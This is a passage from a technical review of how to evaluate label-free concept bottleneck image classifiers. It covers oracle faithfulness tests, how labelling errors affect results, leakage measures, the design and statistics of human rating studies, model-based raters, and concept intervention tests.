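| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| LF-CBM, true labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| LF-CBM, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
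| LF-CBM, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer's accuracy is at least 99 percent in every row, while the oracle's ranges from 4 to 100 percent. Guessing would give about 3 percent.

Plain concept accuracy ranks VLG-CBM well above LF-CBM with CLIP labels, but the oracle ranks it below. This is probably because the concepts are rare. If the 36 classes combine four shapes, three colours and three textures, each picture shows 3 of 10 concepts. A layer with no false positives that found only half of the concepts present would have 85 percent accuracy. That would fit Schmalwasser and colleagues' observation that Grounding DINO struggled to detect these concepts at all.

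The second row has the opposite pattern, with 70 percent concept accuracy and 99 percent oracle accuracy. Those scores probably put the pictures in the right order but have the wrong cut-off between present and absent. An oracle that compares the scores for red, blue and green depends only on the order. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off either, so it would probably have been consistent with the oracle's accuracy in both cases.

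The oracle is a strict test because the shape, colour and texture all have to be right. If errors in the three were independent, a result of 54 percent would mean that each was right about 81 percent of the time. A few unfaithful concepts can also make the result low even when the others are faithful. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly, and the layer's scores for those two stayed faithful, but VLG-CBM still got only 4 percent.

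The 4 percent figure shows that a trained final layer can completely hide a labelling failure, but Elements is so far outside Grounding DINO's usual domain that the figure doesn't indicate how often such failures happen with photos of birds.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each learned row of $W_c$ and the row that true labels produce. This measure is less useful because very different rows can give the same scores when the backbone's outputs vary in only a few directions. For example, the LF-CBM trained with random errors has 98 percent concept accuracy, but its cosine similarity is only 0.02, about the same as for the bad models.

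For real photos, the tester needs a rule that maps concepts to classes. Without an exact rule, the tester can train a final layer to predict classes from the true concept labels, then put the model's scores on the same scale as the labels and feed them to that layer. A large drop in accuracy means that the scores don't behave like the concepts they are named after. Without the rescaling, a harmless difference in units would look like a failure.

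### Why random label errors do less harm than systematic ones

A quarter of the labels were wrong in the LF-CBM row with random errors, and the oracle still got 98 percent. To see why, let $c$ be the true label for one concept (0 or 1), $\tilde c$ the surrogate label and $p$ the probability that the concept layer predicts. Training on surrogate labels with the usual loss stops when the average of $(p-\tilde c)\,z$ over the images is zero. The slope of the loss on the *true* labels at that point is

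$$\mathbb{E}[(p-c)\,z]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-\tilde c)\,z]}_{0}+\mathbb{E}[(\tilde c-c)\,z]=\mathbb{E}[(\tilde c-c)\,z]$$

If the label errors $\tilde c-c$ are unrelated to the backbone's output $z$, the slope is zero, and training on the true labels would have given the same weights.

Random flips don't quite meet this condition. A flip can only add 1 where the concept is absent and subtract 1 where it is present, so the errors are related to the concept itself. The effect is mild, though. With a 25 percent flip rate, photos with the concept have a positive label 75 percent of the time and photos without it 25 percent of the time. The layer can do no better than predict 0.75 and 0.25, which brings the scores closer together but keeps their order and the cut-off at one half.

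Systematic labelling errors change what the score measures. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labelling model that marks "boat" in every photo with water. Suppose 20 of 100 photos show a boat on water, 30 show water with no boat, and 50 show neither. The labels are 70 percent correct, and the layer learns to detect water. If random flips had made 30 percent of the labels wrong, the layer would still learn to detect boats, given enough photos.

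A rare concept can need a lot of training data to overcome random label errors. If 60 of 6,000 training photos show the concept and a quarter of the labels flip at random, 45 positive labels are correct and 1,485 are wrong. The errors average out in theory, but a layer with 512 weights per concept may fit some of them.

A tester who has true labels for a sample can check for systematic errors by correlating each concept's label errors with each dimension of the backbone's output. On Elements and on 50 CUB attributes, the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the output, while errors from randomly flipped labels did not. Some of the correlation on CUB may come from the annotators, who can also make systematic errors, such as labeling every rufous belly red.

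The size of the correlation is a poor guide to choosing a labelling model. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, and Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. But of the three models trained on these labels, the one trained on Grounding DINO's did worst on the oracle test and the one trained on DINOv3's did best.

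### How good the labelling models are

Srivastava and colleagues compared Grounding DINO's labels with the CUB attributes at three confidence thresholds. VLG-CBM uses 0.15.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 71.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.15 | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| 0.20 | 71.2% | 87.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 lowers recall by 12 points without improving precision. The detector's confidence therefore hardly separates correct labels from incorrect ones, so tuning the threshold won't remove the false positives.

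Debole and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for three labelling models. Their figures average over concepts and are precision, then recall.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three models perform poorly on Shapes3d, although its concepts are basic colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images are too unlike the training data, which is also the likely problem on Elements. CLIP is weak on real birds too. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) also found this weakness, with CLIP's average CUB score at 15.58 when the named part was visible and 15.61 when it was not.

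Grounding DINO's precision on CUB is 0.97 here and 0.72 in the earlier comparison, possibly because the prompts differed. If the detector receives only the attributes listed for the species in the photo, and the reference labels are also assigned by species, nearly every box counts as correct, whatever it contains. Anyone reporting a labelling model's precision should also report which concepts the model was given.

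De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with the annotators' for 293 CUB attributes, using 25 photos for each. The labels matched 65.9 percent of the time when the model was given only the concept's name and a grid of photos, and 69.5 percent when it was also given 25 example photos of the concept. Showing it the photos one at a time raised agreement to 74.0 percent but would multiply the labelling cost by 25, to about $9,250 for ImageNet.

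These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the attributes were present. De Santis and colleagues say they selected the photos at random. A typical CUB photo has about 30 of the 312 attributes, so answering "absent" every time would agree with roughly 90 percent of the labels in a random sample. If half the photos showed the attribute, the same strategy would get 50 percent, and 74 percent would be a good result. Precision and recall would have resolved this ambiguity. The gain from example photos is easier to trust, because both conditions used the same photos.

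### Checking a model that has no true labels

Without true labels, a tester has to label some photos, but a few hundred per concept are enough. The number of photos that show the concept matters most. If 2 percent of photos show it, a random sample of 500 contains about ten that do, and a ROC-AUC of 0.80 measured on that sample has a standard error of about 0.08. With 50 photos that show the concept and 450 that don't, the standard error is about 0.04.

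It helps to look for photos that show the concept, for example by sampling species that a field guide lists as having the feature, along with similar species that lack it. Choosing the highest-scoring photos would distort the result because it leaves out photos where the model missed the concept. The person labelling shouldn't see the score or the predicted class. The most important concepts to check are those that appear most often in the model's explanations, and a random sample of the rest gives an idea of the whole vocabulary.

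A second labelling model can substitute for hand labelling with less work, provided that it differs from the model that supplied the concept layer's training labels. A person can check the photos on which the two models disagree, but a small hand-labelled sample is still necessary because both models may make the same mistake.

Some post-hoc CBMs learn each concept from a separate image collection, such as Broden, and for these there is a warning sign that needs no concept labels from the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues borrow a bound from the theory of transferring classifiers between datasets:

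$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac12\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{aux}}$ are the concept layer's errors on the task's images and on the separate collection. $\hat d$ measures how much the backbone's outputs differ between the two sets of images, $\Omega$ accounts for the limited sample size, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer can reach on the two sets. To estimate $\hat d$, the tester trains a linear classifier to predict from an image's backbone output which set the image came from. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, then $\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is perfect.

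On Elements, $\hat d$ had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept layers' actual loss of accuracy on new images. With Broden and CUB the correlation was above 0.85, though two datasets allow only four pairings. The bound is of little use as an estimate of the error, because it is at least 1 when the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, and any model satisfies that. A linear classifier on 2,048 numbers will often come close to perfect separation. $\hat d$ is better suited to choosing between several possible image collections.

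### Measuring leakage directly

Accurate concept scores can still leak class information. Almost all proposed measures of this leakage compare the scores with true concept labels, which a label-free model doesn't have.

Debole and colleagues define one such measure, LEAK. They sort the concepts by how strongly the true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. They then train one linear classifier on the first $\ell$ true labels and another on the model's scores for the same $\ell$ concepts, and take the difference in F1:

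$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{scores}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\qquad \text{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,0)$$

$Z$ is 1 minus the average of $F_1^{\text{true}}$, so its maximum is 1. Concepts that barely relate to the class should predict it poorly, so if their scores predict it well, the scores must contain information beyond the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
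|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

A model can have a low LEAK value because it predicts the class badly, as Debole and colleagues warn. VLG-CBM's 0.06 on Shapes3d, for example, comes with a class F1 of only 0.52. The near-zero values on CUB probably have a different cause. If the reference attributes are the majority-vote ones, they are the same for every image of a species, so they predict the species extremely well and leave the concept scores little room to do better. The rank correlation of 0.97 between class F1 and LEAK on CUB is then partly built in, because a higher class F1 directly raises the gap that LEAK measures.

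An information-theoretic version, which Schmalwasser and colleagues take from Makonnen and colleagues (2025), measures how much the scores reveal about the class once the true concepts are known:

$$I(Y;\hat C\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid C,\hat C)$$

The difference $H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, \hat C)$ measures how much the concept scores $\hat C$ reveal about the class $Y$ beyond the true concepts $C$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. A tester can estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together, then comparing their log losses on held-out images.

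The measure can't detect anything when the true concepts determine the class, because no uncertainty about the class is left for the scores to reduce. On Elements, the shape, colour and texture fix the class, so the correct value is zero for every model. Schmalwasser and colleagues' estimates of 0.0040 to 0.0048 are therefore probably estimation error. CUB's majority-vote labels have the same problem if each species has a unique combination of attributes.

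The stricter condition in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* avoids this problem because it covers all information about the image, not just the class. But it also counts harmless information, and it too needs the true concept labels.

Leakage measures also don't replace a check of the concepts themselves. NICC, the other measure Schmalwasser and colleagues tried, is zero by definition when the oracle replaces the trained final layer, even if the concept scores are badly wrong.

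An older test needs no concept labels for the photos, so it works on a label-free model. Debole and colleagues trace it to several papers, including one by Havasi and colleagues (2022). The tester lists concepts that should be irrelevant to the class, trains a classifier on only their scores, and measures its accuracy. For bird species, the list could include "a bird", "feathers" and "an outdoor photo". High accuracy would be strong evidence of leakage, though some of it could be legitimate, since seabirds appear in different settings from woodpeckers.

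With a small hand-labelled sample, a tester can compute a version of the conditional measure for a single concept. The tester collects photos of two species that both have yellow bellies, keeps only those where the belly is visible and yellow, and computes a ROC-AUC for telling the species apart from the "yellow belly" score. A value near 0.5 means the score doesn't separate them. A high value means the score carries extra information about the species, and the tester can then look at the photos to see whether the difference comes from a brighter yellow or from something unrelated to the belly.

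## Collecting human ratings of concepts and explanations

A hand-labelled sample can show whether the "yellow belly" score tracks whether a bird has a yellow belly, but not whether an explanation makes sense to people. Most human studies of label-free models ask crowd workers for a quicker judgement, and the question determines which kind of faithfulness, if any, the answers measure.

| Question | What the rater sees | What the answer bears on |
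|---|---|---|
| Does the concept describe this class? | A concept name and images of the class | The quality of the concept list, not faithfulness |
| Is the concept visible in these images? | A concept name and images that score high on it | Concept faithfulness, for high scores only |
| Which explanation is better? | One image and two lists of concepts | Plausibility |
| What will the model predict? | The explanation without the prediction | Decision faithfulness |
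| What is the right answer? | An image with the model's help | Usefulness, not faithfulness |

### Rating one concept at a time

Yang and colleagues used human ratings to evaluate LaBo's concepts. They sampled 20 classes from each of 11 datasets and took the five concepts with the largest weights for each class. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each concept. The workers saw ten images of the class and picked those that the concept described, and the share they picked is the concept's factuality. Groundability is the same share for the ten images that CLIP scored highest for the concept.

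| Version of LaBo | Factuality | Groundability |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Phrases chosen at random, not by the selection algorithm | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| Final layer starts from random weights | 14.1% | 20.2% |

For the full method, workers accepted fewer than two of the ten images that CLIP ranked highest. Flaws in GPT-3's phrases explain some of this, since workers marked up to 23 percent of the concepts as non-visual, nonsensical or containing unknown words. The selection algorithm also lowered groundability by eight points. Yang and colleagues suggest the algorithm favours specific phrases that CLIP finds hard to match.

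Factuality is a poor guide to concept faithfulness. The full method starts training with higher weights between each class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for it, and these initial weights alone account for ten points of factuality. They have no effect on the concept scores, which come directly from CLIP.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested all 4,505 concepts in LF-CBM's ImageNet model. For each concept, three workers saw the ten validation images with the highest scores and rated how well the concept's name matched them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.91, compared with 3.65 for neurons in the ordinary ResNet-50. Those neurons were named by CLIP-Dissect, which compares a neuron's activity with CLIP's image-text similarities. Workers agreed or strongly agreed with the name 76.4 percent of the time for LF-CBM and 65.2 percent for the ResNet-50.

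Four of the researchers then rated 100 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They gave LF-CBM 3.66 and the ResNet-50 3.30, while crowd workers gave the same neurons 3.93 and 3.68. Both groups preferred LF-CBM, but the crowd workers rated about 0.3 points higher, so a difference between models is easier to trust than a single score such as 3.91. The study also lacks a baseline showing how workers would rate a name that belonged to a different neuron.

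The ten images that score highest on a concept are 0.02 percent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. An explanation usually depends on much lower scores, where the concept's name may no longer fit the images. Ratings of the top ten therefore can't replace a ROC-AUC computed on a hand-labelled sample.

### Choosing between two explanations

In a second study, Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers an image with the top five concepts from each of two models and asked which explanation was more reasonable. They compared LF-CBM with three alternatives, using 350 images per alternative and three workers per comparison. Workers preferred LF-CBM to an ordinary ResNet-50 in 64.2 percent of comparisons, and to a ResNet-50 with a sparse final layer in 65.2 percent.

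Those figures rose to 74.4 and 78.8 percent after the researchers dropped every worker who had given an inconsistent response, such as rating both models equally reasonable but also giving a reason for preferring one. A filter like this removes people who choose "equal", which alone can raise the winner's share. It is also more likely to remove workers who complete more tasks. Someone who gives an inconsistent response on 2 percent of tasks has a 10 percent chance of removal after five tasks and an 87 percent chance after 100. Testers should fix the exclusion rule before collecting data and report the results with and without it, as Oikarinen and colleagues did.

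Workers also never saw "NOT" reasons, because the researchers showed only concepts with positive scores and positive weights. On birds, "NOT" reasons make up almost a quarter of LF-CBM's top five, so people in a study with this design would rate a simpler explanation than the model's real one.

Srivastava and colleagues adapted this design to compare VLG-CBM with two baselines, LF-CBM and LM4CV. For each baseline, they sampled 200 images and collected three ratings per image. A rating of 5 means that VLG-CBM's explanation is strongly more reasonable, 3 means that the two are equal, and 1 means that the baseline's is strongly more reasonable.

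| Comparison | VLG-CBM | Rival | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With LF-CBM | 3.33 | 2.67 | 1.54 |
| With LM4CV | 3.38 | 2.62 | 1.54 |

The competing model's score is always 6 minus VLG-CBM's, so it adds no information. In the comparison with LF-CBM, VLG-CBM scores 0.33 above neutral, about a fifth of the standard deviation. If the ratings were normally distributed, about 58 percent of them would favor VLG-CBM.

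If all 600 ratings were independent, the standard error would be $1.54/\sqrt{600} = 0.063$, and the lead would be more than five standard errors. But three people who rate the same image see the same two lists. If VLG-CBM happens to do well on that image, all three ratings tend to be high, so the second and third add less information than ratings of new images would. With $n$ ratings in total, $m$ per image and a correlation $\rho$ between ratings of the same image, the standard error is

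$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation. A correlation of 0.3 gives 0.080, and a correlation of 1 gives 0.109, the same as for 200 independent ratings. The lead is still three standard errors in that extreme case.

Workers who rate many images cause a similar problem, because someone who likes short lists will favour the same model every time. Srivastava and colleagues don't say how many workers took part. If 20 workers gave 30 ratings each, with a correlation of 0.1 between ratings from the same worker, the standard error would be about 0.12 even if shared images had no effect. So VLG-CBM's lead is probably real, but it is small and measured less precisely than it would be with 600 independent ratings.

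The standard deviation of 1.54 is higher than the 1.41 that workers would produce by picking one of the five answers at random, so many answers were at the extremes, in both directions. Either VLG-CBM was much better on some images and much worse on others, or people disagreed strongly about the same image. The study doesn't report a measure of agreement between raters, which would distinguish these explanations.

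Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) report rater agreement in *CBX-Bench*. They compared every pair of LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite on 300 images from CUB, ImageNet-100 and Places365, which gave 900 comparisons. Three raters, mostly students, judged each comparison, and could choose a model or answer "equally good" or "equally bad". When the researchers counted both of those answers as a tie, all three raters agreed on 31.4 percent of comparisons, two agreed on 56.4 percent, and all three differed on the rest.

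Based on these counts, any two raters gave the same answer about 50 percent of the time, compared with roughly 35 percent if they had guessed at the same overall rates. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore between 0.2 and 0.25. People agree only weakly on which explanation is better, so a tester needs many images to detect a modest difference.

### Whether people can predict the model

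Asking people to predict the model's output is harder to set up but comes closer to measuring decision faithfulness. Wong and colleagues showed workers five features that the model's final layer used for one class, with their weights. The features had no names, only pictures of what activated them, and the workers didn't know the class. The workers then chose which of three images the model would score highest for that class.

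Workers chose correctly 63.0 percent of the time with a sparse final layer and 35.6 percent with a dense one. Guessing would give 33.3 percent. Both measured results come from about 1,000 tasks each and have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Hiding the class matters because a worker who knew the class was "quill" could pick the picture of a quill without using the explanation.

Sparsity made a large difference here but hardly changed workers' preferences in Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison. A tester who wants to know whether sparsity helps should therefore ask for predictions instead of preferences.

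Wong and colleagues tested unnamed features of an ordinary network. Repeating the test on a CBM requires concept names, which can reveal the class. One solution is to include many images that the model misclassifies, so that knowing the right answer doesn't reveal the model's answer.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether explanations help people get the right answer themselves. They ran two studies with 705 participants in total, one on identifying fraudulent emails and one on telling apart two similar sparrow species. Each participant classified ten items, with no help, with the model's label only, with the label and six concepts, or with concepts they could also change. The model was wrong on two of the ten items.

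On the emails, participants were 76 percent accurate without help, 81 percent with the label alone and 83 percent with concepts, whether or not they could change the concepts. The three kinds of help did not differ significantly. But on emails that the model misclassified, participants who saw the concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who saw only the label. A study that used only correct predictions would have missed this benefit. Across both studies, concepts raised accuracy above the unaided and label-only levels only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively changed them.

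These models learned their concepts from human labels, so the results show what explanations can do when the concept scores are reasonably good. Bogani and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models, which suit any rating study because they estimate a separate baseline for each participant and each item and so account for repeated ratings.

### How many concepts people can use

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured how people cope with longer lists of concepts. In the study, 125 workers saw photos of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see. The page turned the ticks into scores for four scene classes, and workers then guessed the model's prediction. A fourth group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

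| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that workers ticked | Correct prediction of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | none to tick | 60.0% |

Except for the example images, the last column shows how often the concepts that workers ticked pointed to the model's class. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images where the true concept labels would have led to that class, so workers who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100 percent. Workers spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, which may be why they missed more concepts with 32.

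The drop from 71.7 to 56.8 percent is a little over two standard errors, if the reported spread is between workers. The 4.8-point gap between eight concepts and example images is smaller than one standard error, because each of those groups had only 25 people. So the study gives decent evidence that long lists make people miss concepts, but it can't show whether concepts help people predict the model's output better than examples do.

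Workers also chose their preferred explanation length from five options, after seeing how well explanations of each length matched the model. Twenty-eight percent chose 8 concepts, 33 percent chose 16 and 21 percent chose 32. Only 6 percent chose 64, which leaves 12 percent for 4. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts.

This evidence doesn't show that NEC should be 5. Srivastava and colleagues cite no experiment for their choice of five. The ticking task had no five-concept group, and far more people preferred 8 or 16 concepts than 4 when they could see the benefit of the extra ones. Wong and colleagues' sparse ImageNet layer used about 20 features per class, so their result supports sparsity in general but not a limit of five. NEC 5 is a reasonable convention, but needing ten concepts doesn't show that a model is too complex for people to understand.

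The limit of 32 doesn't transfer directly to NEC either. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the concepts a person had to check in a photo for four classes at once, while a CBM user usually reads a few concepts that the model has already scored. The number of concepts that contribute to the predicted class is a closer equivalent than NEC.

### How false concept scores earn good ratings

Suppose the score named "black v on the back" actually detects Bobolinks. Its ten highest-scoring photos will all show Bobolinks, and raters who see black markings on most of the backs will approve the name. But the score would be just as high for a Bobolink whose back is out of view. Testers can check for this by including photos of Bobolinks with their backs hidden and photos of other species that have a black v on the back.

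Shuffling concept names across the whole vocabulary gives a baseline rating for mismatched names. A stricter control shows raters phrases picked at random from GPT-3's list for the predicted class, in the same format as the real explanation. Those phrases suit the species but don't depend on the photo, so the difference between the two ratings measures what the concept scores add. If raters like both equally, their ratings reflect GPT-3's knowledge of birds.

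That lead may be small, so the study has to be large enough to detect it. With a standard deviation of 1.54, detecting a lead of 0.2 points four times out of five takes about 465 independent ratings. If each image gets three ratings, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the study needs about 250 images. For a fixed number of ratings, using more images with fewer raters each gives a more precise average, but some images need at least two raters to measure agreement.

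Hiding the models' names is not enough to blind raters, who can learn to recognise a model from its "NOT" reasons, its long phrases or its place on the screen. Randomising the order and using one format for both models removes some of these cues. It is also better to hide the class when asking whether a concept is visible, since a rater who expects Bobolinks to have a black v may report seeing one.

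Studies that use only correctly classified images, like Oikarinen and colleagues' paired comparison, leave out the cases where plausible and faithful explanations are most likely to differ. If a model mistakes a Bobolink for a blackbird because it scored the wings as entirely black, a faithful explanation will list a feature that the bird lacks, and raters will dislike the explanation. For these images, it is better to ask raters whether a concept is present than which explanation is better. Karadag and colleagues included errors by choosing images on which each model's accuracy was within two points of its accuracy on the full test set.

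### Multimodal models as raters

Karadag and colleagues used their human comparisons to check whether models that take images and text can replace the raters. Five small open-weight models each score an explanation from 1 to 9, and the benchmark adds the five scores.

| Human reference | Agreement with the five-model total | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| Clear preferences and ties | 56.9% | 34.9% |
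| Clear preferences, all three raters agree | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The best single model agreed with 63.3 percent of people's clear preferences. Adding several models' scores helps partly because the totals rarely tie. A single model often gives two explanations the same score, which counts as a miss when people preferred one.

The 83.3 percent figure is uncertain because the published percentages fit a sample of only 24 comparisons, from eight images, which would give a 95 percent interval of about 64 to 93 percent. The 70.7 percent figure fits 297 comparisons from 99 images, but it is slightly optimistic because Karadag and colleagues used the same human data to choose this scale and this way of combining scores from among 21 options.

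The benchmark scores each explanation separately because asking a model to compare two explanations directly gave unreliable results. Swapping their order changed the preferred model in 17 to 33 percent of comparisons, depending on the rater.

The benchmark's design limits what its scores can show about faithfulness. It rescales the top five contributions to add up to 1, so a dense model whose top five account for 0.2 percent of the total looks as complete as a sparse one. The prompt defines its "Concept Faithfulness" criterion as whether the weights "reflect plausible discriminative importance", and a rater that sees only the image and the list can judge only plausibility. Karadag and colleagues themselves warn against reading the rankings as proof of faithfulness.

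Some models' scores also differ very little. On ImageNet-100, VLG-CBM scores 0.5528 and CBM-Suite 0.5495, a gap of about 0.13 points on a total that runs from 5 to 45. These scores come from 100 images and have no error bars. The top model on CUB and ImageNet-100 is CaBM, which explains its predictions through image captions. The human study did not include it, so nobody has checked whether the model raters and people agree about its explanations. Three of the benchmark's five authors also developed CaBM.

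The alternative annotator test checks whether a model rates as well as a person. It leaves out one human rater at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the test to a text task with three annotators and 120 questions. The model passed with a winning rate of 0.67, meaning it did at least as well as two of the three people after an allowance for its lower cost. Such tests need human ratings of the explanations under study, because a model that rates one kind well may not rate another well.

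Model raters are most useful for running the random-name controls at scale. If real explanations and phrases drawn at random from the class's list get the same total score, the scores carry no information about the concept layer. The raters should also differ from the model that labelled the concepts. For example, InternVL3.5 labelled the concepts in one version of M-CBM and is also one of the benchmark's five raters, so it could approve its own labelling mistakes.

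## Testing the model by intervention

People can rate an explanation highly even if the model would have made the same prediction without any of the concepts in it. An intervention directly tests whether the prediction depends on those concepts. The tester changes a concept score, a weight or the image and records how the prediction changes. Each of the four common kinds of intervention needs its own control.

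| Test | What the tester changes | What it measures | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting concepts | Swaps predicted concept scores for true values | Whether better concept values give better classes | Swap in the model's own yes/no answers |
| Deleting concepts | Removes the top contributors from the class scores | Whether the prediction depends on the listed concepts | Delete concepts of similar size that are not on the list |
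| Editing weights | Changes one concept's final-layer weights for two classes | Whether a fix for one photo also fixes others | Make the same edit on an unrelated concept |
| Editing the image | Adds or removes the feature in the photo | Whether the score follows the named feature | Make an edit of the same size elsewhere |

### Correcting concepts one at a time

Koh and colleagues introduced the correction test along with the CBM. The tester runs the model on a test image, replaces one predicted concept with its true value from the dataset's labels, and recomputes the class. Repeating this with two concepts, then three, and so on gives a curve of class error against the number of corrections. The test simulates an expert who can't name a bird's species but can see that its wing is black.

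Their model grades arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts. Correcting two of these concepts cut the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The result depends on whether the final layer was trained on the true concept labels or on the concept layer's predictions. The version trained on true labels was slightly worse with no corrections but better with all ten, because corrected values resemble its training inputs. Label-free models train their final layers on predicted scores, so corrected values always differ somewhat from their training inputs. Koh and colleagues also found that corrections helped less when the final layer was linear, as it is in most label-free models, and they couldn't explain why.

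In one experiment, training both layers together with too little weight on the concept labels produced a model that still graded x-rays well, but correcting its concept predictions slightly raised the error.

For bird images, one correction sets the whole group of attributes that describe the same property, such as wing colour. The tester corrects a concept only if the part of the bird it describes is visible in the photo.

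The "true" values on CUB are the majority-vote labels, so each correction also gives the model information about the species. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic partly for this reason.

### Which concept to correct first

Koh and colleagues corrected bird concepts in random order, which wastes many of the corrections. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared random order with five other rules. The three most useful to a tester are:

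- Uncertainty: start with the concept whose predicted probability is closest to one half.
- Contribution: start with the concept whose absolute contributions, summed over all classes, are largest.
- Expected change: compute the class probabilities with the concept set to absent and then to present, weight the two changes by how likely each answer is, and start with the largest.

On CUB, halving the class error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty. When whole groups were corrected, it took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty, and the contribution rule was no longer better than random order. On a skin-disease dataset, expected change worked best, but it improved on random order by a smaller margin.

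Two models' curves are therefore comparable only if the tester used the same rule, grouping and source of answers for both. Plotting the curve for a random order is also useful, because a good rule can make a mediocre model look easy to correct.

### Label-free models have no true value to insert

A label-free concept score is usually a similarity or a standardised number. If the "yellow belly" score is 0.6 and the user can see a yellow belly, it isn't obvious what the corrected score should be. The photos also have no concept labels, so the tester has to collect them.

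The usual workaround comes from Koh and colleagues, whose bird classifier also took unbounded scores. To correct a concept, they set its score to the 95th percentile of its training scores if the concept was present and to the 5th if absent. They describe this as ad hoc and suspect that it made corrections less effective. A version whose final layer took probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error without them was higher, at 22.4 percent instead of 19.9.

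The percentile rule fails for rare concepts. If only 2 percent of photos show a concept, the 95th percentile of even a perfect score falls among the photos without it, so "correcting" the concept to present inserts a value that means it is absent. Many CUB attributes are probably rare enough for this to matter.

A small hand-labelled sample gives better values. The tester can set "present" to the median score of the photos that show the concept and "absent" to the median score of the others. Fitting a logistic regression from score to label on the same sample also gives the probability that each concept is present, which the uncertainty and expected-change rules need.

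### Why a correct answer can make the prediction worse

Suppose species A and B have equally yellow bellies, but the model's "yellow belly" score $s$ leaks which species is in the photo. If B's class score minus A's is $3s - 4.5$, the model predicts B when $s$ is above 1.5. For a photo of species A with $s = 1.1$, the difference is −1.2, so the model correctly predicts A.

Now a user confirms that the belly is yellow. This moves the score to the 95th percentile, say 1.7, so the difference becomes +0.6 and the model switches to B. The user was right and the model had already predicted the concept correctly, but replacing the score erased the extra information that the final layer used. If the score had tracked only yellow bellies, it would not have helped tell A from B, and there would have been no reason for the final layer to weight it differently for the two.

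If predictions get worse as more concepts are corrected, this may be a sign of leakage. Unlike leakage measures that compare scores with concept labels, this test measures how leakage affects the prediction. But a badly chosen replacement value can produce the same result, so the two causes need separate checks.

### The robots benchmark

With real datasets, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the model or the labels. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, NeurIPS 2026) introduces two synthetic benchmarks in which a program generates every image, so every concept in each image is known.

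The first has pictures of two types of robot, Glorps and Drents. Each robot has nine body parts, and each part has two main forms, such as a round or square head. A known rule turns the parts into a probability of being a Glorp. Five parts count equally, pointy feet count a little more, and knees and elbows count against being a Glorp. The two types are equally common, so random guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

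Skirzyński and colleagues measure the value of a CBM by comparing it, after corrections, with an ordinary network $f_0$ that has no concepts:

$$\mathrm{Gain}(f,f_0)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(t(g(x),x))=y\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f_0(x)=y\big]$$

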